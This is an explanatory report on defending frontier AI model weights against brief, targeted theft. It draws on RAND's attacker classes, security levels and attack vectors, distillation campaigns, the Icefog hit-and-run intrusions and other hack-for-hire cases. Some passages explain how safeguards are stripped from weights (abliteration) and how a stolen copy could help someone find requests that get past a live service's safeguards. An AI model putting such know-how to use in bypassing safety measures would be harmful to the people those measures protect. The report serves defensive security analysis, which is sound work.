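# Protecting frontier model weights against brief, targeted intrusions

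## Model weights and the elements of a threat model

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer sets up an architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of calculations, and training adjusts the billions of numbers inside it until the model performs well enough to use. Once the developer has finished a version, its weights are frozen, meaning that they no longer change, even when the model answers users. The weights are stored as files, which run to terabytes for a frontier model (one that matches or beats the most capable models of its time), according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. Much of the language that people use about protecting weights comes from that report.

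The weights contain most of what is expensive to produce in a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and reproducing the weights would also require the training data and the research behind them. Someone with a copy needs only hardware to run it on and the architecture, which RAND thinks a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. Running a model is cheap by comparison, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, and a thousand of them make about 750 words). At that price, the money reported for training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The figures are two years old and prices have changed since, but the gap is wide enough to allow for large errors.

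### Why a copy is enough, and where the copies are

Much of what stops people from misusing a commercial model runs on the developer's own machines and does not protect a copy of the weights run elsewhere. Customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), a channel between their software and the developer's, so the developer can monitor requests and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic recently banned and reported accounts after finding that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons work.

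A stolen model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, since they are part of the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can change them. CBS News describes a technique called abliteration that removes a model's safety constraints. The article is about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS that the safeguards on such a model are "effectively meaningless". The safeguards on a stolen model would be about as weak. Companies that publish weights usually also publish working software and instructions, which a thief may lack. Lacking them would slow the thief down, but it would not restore the safeguards.

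RAND lists five environments in which a developer has to protect its model weights: training, research on the finished model, internal use by the company's own staff, the public API, and premises where a separate organisation runs the model. The training cluster produces the weights, storage systems keep them, and inference servers hold them to run the model and answer users. Some of those machines may belong to a cloud company. Tom Duff Gordon, a policy chief at OpenAI, told a parliamentary committee that the company does not always control its models when somebody else makes them available, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. He was talking about switching off a dangerous model rather than guarding weights, but a developer that cannot switch off a partner's copy probably has limited say over who can access it.

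RAND's recommendation to keep weights only on servers, and off local devices, suggests that copies sometimes end up on staff laptops. RAND also treats extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route, because a thief can steal a forgotten duplicate however well the company guards the main store. One of its basic recommendations is therefore to gather all copies onto a small number of systems with access controls and monitoring.

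### The five parts

A threat model describes what a defender expects to face, in enough detail to decide which defences are worthwhile. It must specify the asset the attacker wants, who the attacker is, what they know before the operation starts, their route to the asset and out again, and how long the whole operation takes.

In a brief, targeted theft, the asset is the frozen weights of one finished model. The attacker is either a private team or contractor hired to break into systems, possibly by a state, or a team with direct links to a state. The group has picked the model in advance and may have a good idea of where copies are stored and which employees can access them. RAND advises defenders who face serious professionals to assume similar knowledge, since an attacker may have "spent more time researching the system than its developers".

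The intruder's route runs from a first foothold to a machine that holds the weights, and then back out. Moving stolen data out of the owner's systems is called exfiltration, and it is a substantial part of the job when the file is terabytes in size. The intrusion lasts hours, days or weeks. A targeted intrusion that takes pre-chosen data and ends that quickly is called a hit-and-run intrusion. Icefog, an espionage group, worked this way, taking the files it wanted and leaving. Defenders often track dwell time, the time between an intruder's first access and the discovery of the intrusion, but a hit-and-run intruder may be gone before the intrusion is discovered and its dwell time can be measured.

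Changing one element of the threat model can greatly change the defence needed. Suppose the same group wants algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that these are spread over code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can give one away. A cap on outgoing data would do little to prevent that, though it might matter a lot for a weights file of several terabytes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* accepts that a company could reasonably protect its weights at a high level and its insights at a much lower one if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

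### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of protection

RAND's 2024 report introduced five classes of operational capacity for attackers, OC1 to OC5. Each class includes the capabilities of those below it. The table condenses the definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint unchanged, and adds the security level (SL) that RAND matches to each class.

| Class | People | Working time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Level meant to withstand it |
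|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access | SL3 |
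| OC4, standard operations by leading state institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

The working times describe the total effort that goes into an operation, and much of that effort can come before the intrusion begins. Ten professionals could prepare for months and then spend two days inside. An OC number specifies the attacker but not the other elements of the threat model, such as whether the intrusion is brief or long and how much the group knows about its target.

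RAND's claims for the security levels get weaker toward the top. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. Each level has a benchmark, a list of measures that add to those of the levels below. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication. SL2 adds logs of every sensitive interaction, but RAND warns that the SL2 threat model leaves out insiders. From SL3, staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except where the company needs them for production. RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

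These benchmarks rest on expert judgement, mostly from interviews with 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 are probably best read as informed estimates that nobody has tested at scale. RAND (2024) judged that protecting an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers was not yet feasible, and that the necessary measures might take around five years to develop and deploy.

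For the route, RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Flaws in software that the owner has not updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff; exposed passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws in the login system itself |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings; less secure copies |
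| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software; distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps; signals that equipment gives off |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planted devices; armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromised vendors or software components |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; a planted job candidate |

RAND listed a vector if there was evidence of real use, if several experts vouched for real use that had never become public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely. RAND also had experts score how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker. A real campaign usually combines several vectors, and even slow ones can be part of a brief intrusion. Getting a candidate hired takes months, but a group can do that work well ahead, and the part that touches the weights may still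 last only an afternoon. RAND's main lesson from the list is that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

RAND's scheme is still the common vocabulary of the subject, although the clearest evidence is RAND's own continued use of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the attacker classes unchanged, applied most of the attack vectors to algorithmic insights, and added six new vectors.

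### Distillation is a different problem

Two of RAND's AI-specific attack vectors need no break-in, because RAND's scope covers mimicking a model as well as stealing it. One is model extraction, in which someone tries to work out a model's parameters from its answers. The other is distillation, training one model on the answers of another. Developers legitimately distill their own models, but disputes arise when a company distills a rival's model against the rival's terms of use.

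Distillation dominates the public argument about China and American AI. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI warned about it in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had drawn billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, through millions of requests and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

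The agencies' warning contains at least one wrong date or attribution. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and R1, by the agencies' own account, in early 2025. The general charge still has support from the developers. OpenAI disrupted a campaign that began on 1 July and tied a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*. OpenAI also said that the operators had not broken its encryption, reached stored conversations or compromised a database.

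Distillation has little in common with weight theft across the five parts of a threat model. The asset is the model's behaviour, the route is ordinary customer access, and the campaigns last for months. The distiller has to train its own model, which imitates the original mainly in the areas it asked about, while a thief with the weights has the original. The defences also differ. The agencies want developers to watch for accounts with inhuman patterns of use and to degrade the answers they give to suspects. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that a developer can quietly route suspects to a weaker model. These defences depend on every request passing through the developer's service, so they don't work against somebody running a stolen copy elsewhere.

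### What is publicly known about actual theft

*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters article by Alper, reports few known cases of malicious actors stealing model weights, but many complaints of distillation. It covers letters dated 30 September 2026 from Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and what security they had in place. The companies did not immediately respond to Alper's requests for comment.

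In a leak by an authorised recipient, someone whom the developer has allowed to hold the weights passes them on. In a break-in, an outsider gets weights that the developer never meant to share. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. It presents neither as a break-in. The two cases are good evidence that nobody can recall weights once they are out, but very weak evidence of how well a guarded network would hold up against a professional team, because an authorised recipient has no network to defeat. If Alper's few cases are mostly leaks by authorised recipients, there may be no publicly documented hit-and-run theft of a frontier model's weights.

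That would not show that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company might also fail to notice that its weights had been copied. But secrecy is also consistent with there having been no thefts, and the bolder claims have little evidence to support them. Jacob Coxon, who worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The article gives no evidence for the figure, and even if he is right, the spies may not have obtained the weights. Evidence of how a brief, targeted intrusion unfolds has to come from thefts of other kinds of data.

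## Hit-and-run intrusions on record

The fullest public account of a hit-and-run operation dates from 2013. In June of that year, the Moscow security company Kaspersky Lab obtained a malicious email sent to Fuji TV, a Japanese broadcaster. According to Kaspersky Lab's *The Icefog APT*, a set of questions and answers about the case, the company's researchers recognised the attached software as a newer version of a program that had infected Japan's parliament in 2011. They traced the servers behind it and published their findings that September in a long technical report, Kaspersky Lab's *The 'Icefog' APT* (2013). APT stands for advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for a skilled group that targets particular organisations and usually stays inside them for a long time, which Icefog did not do.

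### What Kaspersky observed

The group had been active since at least 2011, mostly in South Korea and Japan. It was interested in government bodies, military contractors, shipbuilders, telecom and satellite operators, technology companies and the media. Kaspersky named several targets, including the defence contractors Lig Nex1 and Selectron, the shipbuilder Hanjin Heavy Industries, and Korea Telecom, but warned that the attackers had not necessarily breached them. The clearest confirmed victims are the two houses of the Japanese parliament.

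The targeted operation that Kaspersky Lab (2013) described probably had only a few dozen victims, all Windows users. Kaspersky announced "several hundred victims", but the rest were Mac users, mostly in China, who had downloaded an infected graphics program from public forums. Kaspersky thought the attackers were testing their software on them. Costin Raiu, who led Kaspersky's research team, saw no evidence that anyone had copied files from the Macs, according to iTnews' *Hacker 'mercenaries' spy on Japan, South Korea*.

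Kaspersky also said the group was attacking the supply chain of Western companies. Selectron, for instance, supplies US-designed components to defence and industrial customers in Korea, Japan and elsewhere. A supplier like that may hold valuable designs belonging to a customer with better security. Kaspersky's report describes no case in which the intruders moved from a supplier into a customer's network, so "supply chain" here mainly refers to the type of victim rather than the route of attack.

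An intrusion began with an email written for a particular person. Opening the attachment installed a backdoor, a hidden program that gives an outsider remote control of the machine. The attachments relied on software flaws that already had fixes, and Kaspersky found no confirmed use of a zero-day (a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't fixed). Once the backdoor was installed, an operator looked through folders and network settings by hand to check that the machine was a real victim's and not a researcher's decoy. If it looked genuine, the operator brought in more tools to collect passwords and reach other machines, then found the files, compressed the large ones and sent them out in parts.

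Kaspersky could describe all this because Icefog's servers logged the operators' commands and the results. The encryption on the logs was weak enough for the researchers to read them. In one, an operator copies files from a USB stick plugged into a Korean-language Windows computer and prepares them for upload. Kaspersky wrote that in many cases the attackers already knew what they were looking for, and that they quickly identified the file names, copied the files and abandoned the victim. Kaspersky doesn't explain how they knew. A client could have told them, or they could have learned it from an earlier theft, since they regularly took address books and email passwords.

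A typical Icefog attack lasted a few days or weeks. The shortest lasted a few hours, according to Vitaly Kamluk, a Kaspersky researcher interviewed in *Hackers-for-hire uncovered using hit-and-run 'Icefog' APT on Mac OS X* (2013), who added that the attackers cleaned up before they left. They set up a server, built a copy of the malware to go with it, attacked, and moved on. The rented hosting ran out within a month or two. An old server's address gave defenders very little information about the next one. Kamluk said investigators had to examine each attack separately because they could not rely on general trends.

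The clean-up can't have been complete, though, because the backdoor outlasted the operation in at least some networks. Kaspersky took control of 13 of the group's domains and recorded which machines still tried to connect to them. It found Windows machines at almost 200 internet addresses in six countries, and attributed much of this traffic to old infections that nobody had removed. The attackers also took passwords for systems inside and outside the victim's network, which would let them return without a backdoor as long as the passwords still worked.

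Tom Kellermann of the security company Trend Micro similarly told Dark Reading (2013) that smash-and-grab spies in general still leave a backdoor on some machine, sometimes a backup server that staff rarely update. Because the attackers' own servers were short-lived, investigators might well have counted one long compromise as two brief intrusions if the same group came back six months later through a new server. Kaspersky's evidence is strong that operators worked fast and then stopped, but weaker on whether they gave up the ability to return.

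### What Kaspersky inferred

The widely repeated estimate that Icefog's team had six to 12 people comes from Kamluk's interview. The main text of Kaspersky's report calls the group small and gives no number. Kamluk contrasted it with NetTraveler, another espionage group, which he put at 50 to 100 people, but he didn't explain how he had counted either. The lower figure for Icefog may come from six abbreviated Chinese names that the report mentions in one version of the backdoor, but those could just as easily belong to the people who wrote the software as to the people who used it. If Kamluk was right, Icefog was about the size of the ten-person team in RAND's OC3 class. It got into defence and government networks through flaws that the victims could already have fixed.

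There is less evidence for the claim that Icefog worked for hire. Kamluk based it on the variety of victims. Raiu told Reuters, in the story that iTnews carried, that "we actually believe they have contracts", and said that the attackers' goals varied. In one case they wanted the detailed budget of a national army, and in others they wanted product blueprints. Roel Schouwenberg, also of Kaspersky, argued in Dark Reading that the speed with which the attackers moved in and out suggests that someone had told them what to take.

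All of this fits other arrangements about as well as it fits a hired gang. A single intelligence agency serving several ministries would also want an army's budget one month and ship designs the next, and its staff would also have instructions. Kaspersky produced no contract, payment or named client. Kamluk acknowledged that Icefog might be state-sponsored, criminal, or both if it had several customers. Kaspersky said in its Q&A that there was no concrete evidence of state sponsorship.

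Kaspersky concluded from internet addresses that some of the people managing the servers were in China, South Korea and Japan, with the most connections coming from China. The code contained comments in Chinese. Raiu couldn't say whether the Chinese government was involved.

Icefog is relevant to defending model weights because its operators knew which files they wanted and left soon after getting them, as Kaspersky saw in the logs. Whether someone hired them is uncertain, but that matters less for defence than for estimating how many such groups exist and how they choose their targets.

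### One gang or several

After Kaspersky published its findings, the attackers shut down all of their known servers. Kaspersky kept watching the domains it controlled and found another version of the backdoor, written in Java, on the networks of three victims in the United States, including a very large independent oil and gas company. Only three of 47 antivirus scanners recognised the program. Kaspersky suggested that the attackers had chosen it for an operation meant to last longer than usual, and concluded that the group's operations were more diverse than it had first thought.

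Westervelt (2014), in *Hackers Hit Three Large U.S. Firms, Smaller MSSPs Should Be On Alert*, reported more firmly that the attackers had established a long-term presence. Kaspersky had only seen infected machines contacting a domain that expired in September 2013 and that it took over the following month. This is good evidence of a backdoor that nobody had removed, but it doesn't show that anyone was still using it.

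A bigger problem for the idea of one small gang emerged six years after the original report. In the conference talk *Into the Fog*, Shen (2019), a researcher at the security company FireEye, looked for Icefog software in attacks since 2013 and found two new Windows versions, from 2014 and 2018. Attackers had used them against Russia, Mongolia, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Turkey, the Philippines and others, a big shift from the earlier targeting of South Korean shipyards. Some of these campaigns were still running in 2019.

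Shen concluded that "Icefog" names malware that several groups share. She listed Roaming Tiger, APT15 and a group she provisionally called Temp Group A, and suspected that APT9 was a fourth. Her evidence included server addresses, registration emails and traces of the same developer's files, and she graded the links between campaigns as weak, medium or strong. She also warned against identifying attackers by their malware alone. Security Affairs' *Hunting the ICEFOG APT group after years of silence* reported her work as proof that the Icefog group was still active, which is close to the mistake she warned against.

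In one of Shen's cases, investigators in 2015 found an Icefog backdoor inside a European agriculture company that had been under persistent attack since 2011. The attackers had got in with other malware and later used the backdoor as one of several tools. This doesn't contradict Kaspersky's logs, because she found a later version and other people may have been using it. But it does mean that a defender who finds Icefog software in a network can infer almost nothing from that about whether the intrusion will be brief.

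Shen's finding also weakens the argument that Icefog was for hire. Kaspersky grouped its victims largely by the malware and servers involved. If more than one group was already sharing the software between 2011 and 2013, Kaspersky could have combined the victims of different groups, which would explain some of the variety that Kamluk took as a sign of paying customers. This is only a possibility, because Shen's evidence of sharing starts in 2014. If it is true, Kaspersky's descriptions of the individual raids would still hold, but much of the reason to think that one gang of mercenaries carried them all out would be gone.

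Some analysts have since linked Icefog to a military unit rather than to mercenaries. Malpedia's *DAGGER PANDA*, an entry in an online catalogue of malware and the groups that use it, lists IceFog as another name for RedFoxtrot and for PLA Unit 69010, part of the Chinese military. If that is right, soldiers carried out at least some of the activity attributed to Icefog. However, lists of aliases merge names that different companies gave to different sets of evidence, and this can easily go wrong when several groups share software.

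### Other groups for hire

Symantec, an American security company, also thought it had found mercenaries. *Hidden Lynx* (Doherty, Gegeny and colleagues, 2013), which it published on 17 September 2013, nine days before Kaspersky announced Icefog, describes a much larger group. According to a summary by the Council on Foreign Relations, the group had operated since 2009 and had targeted more than 100 organisations, just over half of them in the United States. The targets included banks, governments and defence contractors. Symantec estimated that the group employed perhaps 50 to 100 people in at least two teams. It named no clients, and acknowledged that it had inferred that the group worked for hire from the number and range of its targets. Kaspersky used the same reasoning, which has the same weakness here.

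Hidden Lynx still matters to defenders because of its attack on Bit9, a security company whose product let customers run only files that it trusted. According to Symantec's *Hidden Lynx*, a shorter post about the same research, the intruders broke in, quickly found the system Bit9 used to sign trusted files, and signed their own malware with it. They then used the signed malware against their original targets. A professional team could therefore get into a security company and quickly find its most sensitive system. But the intruders used that system in place, while a group that wants model weights has to get a very large file out.

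The evidence for Dark Basin is much better. *Dark Basin* (2020) reports a multi-year investigation by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Dark Basin had targeted thousands of people and hundreds of institutions on six continents, including journalists, officials, hedge funds and American nonprofits working on a campaign called #ExxonKnew. The Hacker News (2020) reported that the operation had lasted seven years and that the researchers linked it to BellTroX, a small IT company in Delhi. Its clients were private investigators working for customers of their own.

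Citizen Lab got much of its evidence from a mistake by Dark Basin, which used web links with sequential codes. By working through the sequence, the researchers recovered almost 28,000 more links containing targets' email addresses, according to SC Media. They then contacted a substantial fraction of the targets. They had first suspected a state, but the targets were often all on one side of a legal dispute, which pointed to private customers. This is still an inference from the choice of targets, but it is stronger than the one about Icefog because a lawsuit narrows down who would want the information. Firmer evidence came later, when an American judge sentenced Aviram Azari, an Israel-based private investigator and a key figure in the operation, to 80 months in prison, according to Citizen Lab's *Jail Time for Private Detective*.

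The best-known evidence of hired intrusions on behalf of a state concerns i-Soon, a Shanghai company whose internal files appeared online in February 2024. The files described work for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. Prosecutors alleged that the company had broken into email accounts, phones, servers and websites from about 2016 to 2023, with targets that included foreign ministries in Asia and critics of the Chinese government. It allegedly charged its clients roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox. Indictments are only allegations, but the leaked files are consistent with them and identify the clients directly, so there is no need to infer the client from the list of victims.

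Prosecutors also said that i-Soon sometimes broke in on its own initiative and then tried to sell what it had found. A contractor that works this way might steal a model before any government has asked for it.

Most hack-for-hire work is very different from stealing a frontier model. Google's *Countering hack-for-hire groups* describes hack-for-hire firms as a separate kind of attacker that specialises in breaking into accounts and taking data as a service. Spyware vendors sell a tool for the customer to operate, while these firms carry out the attack themselves. Google found that they exploit known security flaws when the opportunity arises. An email account usually has one owner and one login, but a well-run store of weights should have several independent barriers. A firm that is good at phishing lawyers may not know how to get past them.

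### How Kaspersky's forecast turned out

In 2013 Raiu predicted that small, focused groups for hire would grow in number and specialise in hit-and-run operations. Kamluk made the same prediction. It was bold because it rested mainly on a single case, in which the group was only inferred to be working for hire.

Raiu's prediction about hacking for hire has held up well. Private clients and at least one government have bought intrusions from outside companies, and Google treats such firms as a separate category. His prediction about size is doubtful. Hidden Lynx was already several times larger than Icefog when he made it, and Dark Basin went after thousands of targets, which isn't what "small, focused" suggests.

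There is little public evidence that these groups came to specialise in hit-and-run work. Bahamut, another hired group, spied on governments, companies and individuals for years, and *This stealthy hacker-for-hire group is using phishing, malicious apps and zero-day attacks* (Dissent, 2020) relays a description of it as patient. A different hired service targeted the owner of a large Russian conglomerate, his family and the heads of his companies from at least September 2020 to August 2021, according to Hi-Network. But a campaign can last for years while each break-in lasts an afternoon, so the length of these campaigns, like Dark Basin's seven years in business, does not show how long any single intrusion lasted.

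Evidence about single intrusions is more telling, and it comes mostly from groups with links to states. In December 2024, US officials said that Chinese spies were still inside American telecom networks about six months after the investigation had begun, The Hacker News reported. Cisco's research arm, Cisco Talos, described another group, UAT-5647, as clearly focused on long-term access to keep taking data of strategic interest. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they fit the older pattern that Raiu expected small gangs to abandon. Staying makes sense for a spy whose target produces new calls and messages every day.

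However, the public record is probably biased against the forecast. Investigators have only hours or days to notice an intruder who takes a few files and cleans up, compared with months for one who stays that long. Schouwenberg argued in 2013 that quick intrusions are generally harder to detect. Kaspersky learned of Icefog's raids because the operators kept thorough logs on poorly protected servers, which a more careful group would not have done. Hit-and-run theft could therefore be much more common than the published cases suggest, although nobody has shown that it is.

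## How stealing weights differs from stealing documents

Thieves mostly stole documents and email in the intrusions that investigators have described in detail. Stealing a finished model's weights differs in some ways that help the thief and others that help the owner, so the lessons from Icefog and similar groups apply only in part.

| Point of comparison | Document collection | Frozen weights | Who gains from the difference |
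|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Often thousands, of uneven value | One model, in one set of files | Attacker |
| Size | Small; the best item may be a few megabytes | Terabytes for a frontier model | Defender |
| Need to search | Considerable, unless a client has named the file | Little, once the thief knows where a copy is | Attacker |
| Value of a partial copy | High, since each document makes sense alone | Low, since the model needs nearly all of its parts | Defender |
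| Value of staying for updates | High while new documents keep arriving | None for that version | Attacker |
| Legitimate copies | Many, on laptops, in email and with partners | Fewer, mostly on servers | Defender |
| What the thief needs to use it | Someone who can read and understand it | Suitable hardware and working software | Defender, mainly against small groups |
| Can the owner cancel it? | No, but the owner can often make the contents obsolete | No | Attacker |

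The owner's biggest natural advantage is that model weights are far larger than documents. A terabyte would hold half a million two-megabyte reports. An intruder can send out a stolen budget in seconds, and the transfer will look like any other traffic. Sending several terabytes of weights takes longer, though how much longer depends on the connection and on how far the thief can compress them first. AI companies constantly move huge files between their own data centres, so size helps only if someone is monitoring transfers and knows where such files normally go.

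The low value of a partial copy strengthens this advantage. If an intruder loses the connection halfway through copying a folder, the documents already copied are still worth reading. In a model, each layer works on the output of the one before, so half of the layers are generally useless without the rest. It would be risky to rely on this too much, however. Researchers have removed whole layers from open-weight models and recovered much of the performance with some retraining, so a well-equipped thief who had nearly all of the weights might be able to make up for the missing part. Frozen weights also don't change, so pieces taken in different weeks still fit together. A defender therefore has to track the total amount of data that has left over a long period, as well as check each connection.

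The main advantage for someone stealing weights is having one known target. They need to find only one copy of the model, whereas a document thief may have to open folders, run searches and copy files that turn out to be worthless, all of which monitoring software can detect. The difference is smaller when the document thief already knows what to look for. Icefog's operators, for example, often seemed to know what they wanted and didn't search for long. A single target also lets the owner concentrate defenses around it.

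A developer has fewer copies of its weights to protect than of its documents, though one with millions of customers still needs copies on many groups of inference servers. But those servers are similar to each other, and few people need to log in to them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that RAND's rule of keeping weights only on servers removes entire categories of attack on laptops and other personal devices. No company could apply the same rule to its documents without stopping work.

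The hardware needed to run a stolen model is a real obstacle for a small criminal gang but hardly one for a state. A thief who only wants to use the model privately needs far fewer machines than a company that serves the public.

The thief also does not need to stay for updates, unlike a spy reading a ministry's mail, so the defender has fewer chances to notice the intrusion. After the theft, a developer has little recourse, because it cannot change how a stolen copy works on someone else's machines, whereas a government can change a stolen negotiating plan. SecurityWeek adds that a skilled intruder can copy weights without altering the original, so the theft may go unnoticed, a serious problem that applies equally to documents.

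A thief stealing weights spends less time searching and more time transferring data than one stealing documents. Monitoring for unusual bulk data movement near the machines that hold the weights will therefore probably protect them better than monitoring for people browsing unfamiliar folders.

### How quickly a stolen model loses value

A stolen ship design may be useful for decades and a negotiating brief for a week. For AI models, there is some data on how long each one remains the most capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The next seventeen leaders, up to June 2026, stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change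 of leader, however small, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

A model that has lost the lead can still be well worth stealing if it is better than the thief's alternatives. The most obvious alternative is a free open-weight model. Epoch AI found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, a capability gap about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if the older closed model was not significantly better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

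A Chinese client would also compare the stolen model with what Chinese companies can build. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

If a group steals the leading model on the day of its release, then on these averages the client has one of the world's best models for about seven weeks, and a model better than any free one for four to six months. If the theft happens three months after release, the advantage over free models lasts only another one to three months. These averages are a rough guide to any single model, and the advantage over free models would last considerably longer during a period without strong new open models.

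A stolen model doesn't get worse over time. If it can find flaws in old software today, it will still be able to do so in two years. But the thief's advantage over someone who stole nothing declines, and building a rival model gets cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 which found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

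This decline helps the defender, because delaying the theft by several months removes much of the reason for it, which is not true of a ship design. It also pushes a thief to act soon after a model is finished, or before its release, which suits a hit-and-run operation better than a slow one. But it weakens the argument that the thief never has to come back. A client who wants to stay near the frontier will need another model within months, so the group has a reason to leave a backdoor, as Icefog seems to have done in some networks.

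### What different thieves would want

Banerjee's short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists the possible motives. The list is one person's judgement, and Banerjee says it was written hastily, but most of the reasoning is easy to check against other evidence.

Banerjee mostly rules out selling access to the public as a motive. A country like Russia could not match OpenAI's prices, because it lacks the chips and the scale. A stolen, unreleased model might attract customers for a while, but its developer could then release the same model and undercut the thief.

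A private sale to another state looks more promising. Banerjee guesses that a buyer might pay $100 million or more, over a thousand times the highest price i-Soon allegedly charged for an email inbox. Banerjee also doubts this guess because a buyer who can wait a few months may get something similar for free, and Epoch's figures support that doubt. A seller can also sell the same copy twice, which should worry a buyer paying for an advantage over rivals. Contractors who steal a model before they have a client would have to find a buyer quickly.

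Other thieves would want to use the model without the developer's safeguards. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development. Such a group doesn't need customers or a large data centre, and may not care whether its copy is still the best available. However, it has little reason to risk stealing weights once an open-weight model is good enough for its purpose, because it can remove the safeguards from that model too.

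The most valuable target may be an unreleased model. If a company's internal model greatly speeds up AI research, a state that steals it could speed up its own. Banerjee's example is a hypothetical model that makes research five times faster. A thief would need plenty of computing power and capable researchers to benefit, so this motive fits a few governments and large companies rather than criminals. A research cluster with an unreleased model therefore needs at least as much protection as the servers that handle customer requests, even though far fewer people know the model exists.

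Some people might steal a model to publish it because they believe all models should be open. Banerjee thinks governments are unlikely to do this, since the developer could prove the model's origin with a hidden trigger phrase, and being exposed for stealing an American model would harm their diplomatic relations. Activists would mind that less, but few of them could carry out the theft.

A thief might also want to study a model to get around it. SecurityWeek gives the example of a bank's fraud detector, whose weights could help criminals avoid detection. A copy of a frontier model could similarly help someone look for requests that get past the live service's safeguards. The copy stays useful for this as long as the developer keeps the original in use, even if other models have surpassed it.

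A hired group may have no use of its own for the weights. The client's purpose determines which version the group targets, how soon it must deliver and whether it should take anything else.

### Closer analogies

A March 2011 theft from RSA Security resembles the theft of weights more closely than document theft does. RSA, an American company, made SecurID tokens, small devices that display a changing six-digit login code. Each token generates its codes from a secret number called a seed. RSA kept the seeds on one well-protected server that it called the "seed warehouse", according to WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*. Security experts want AI companies to store weights in a very similar way. The intruders still stole the seeds. In *It's time to tell the whole truth about the RSA hack*, a retelling of WIRED's article, an RSA analyst reaches the stolen file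 seconds after the intruders have moved it.

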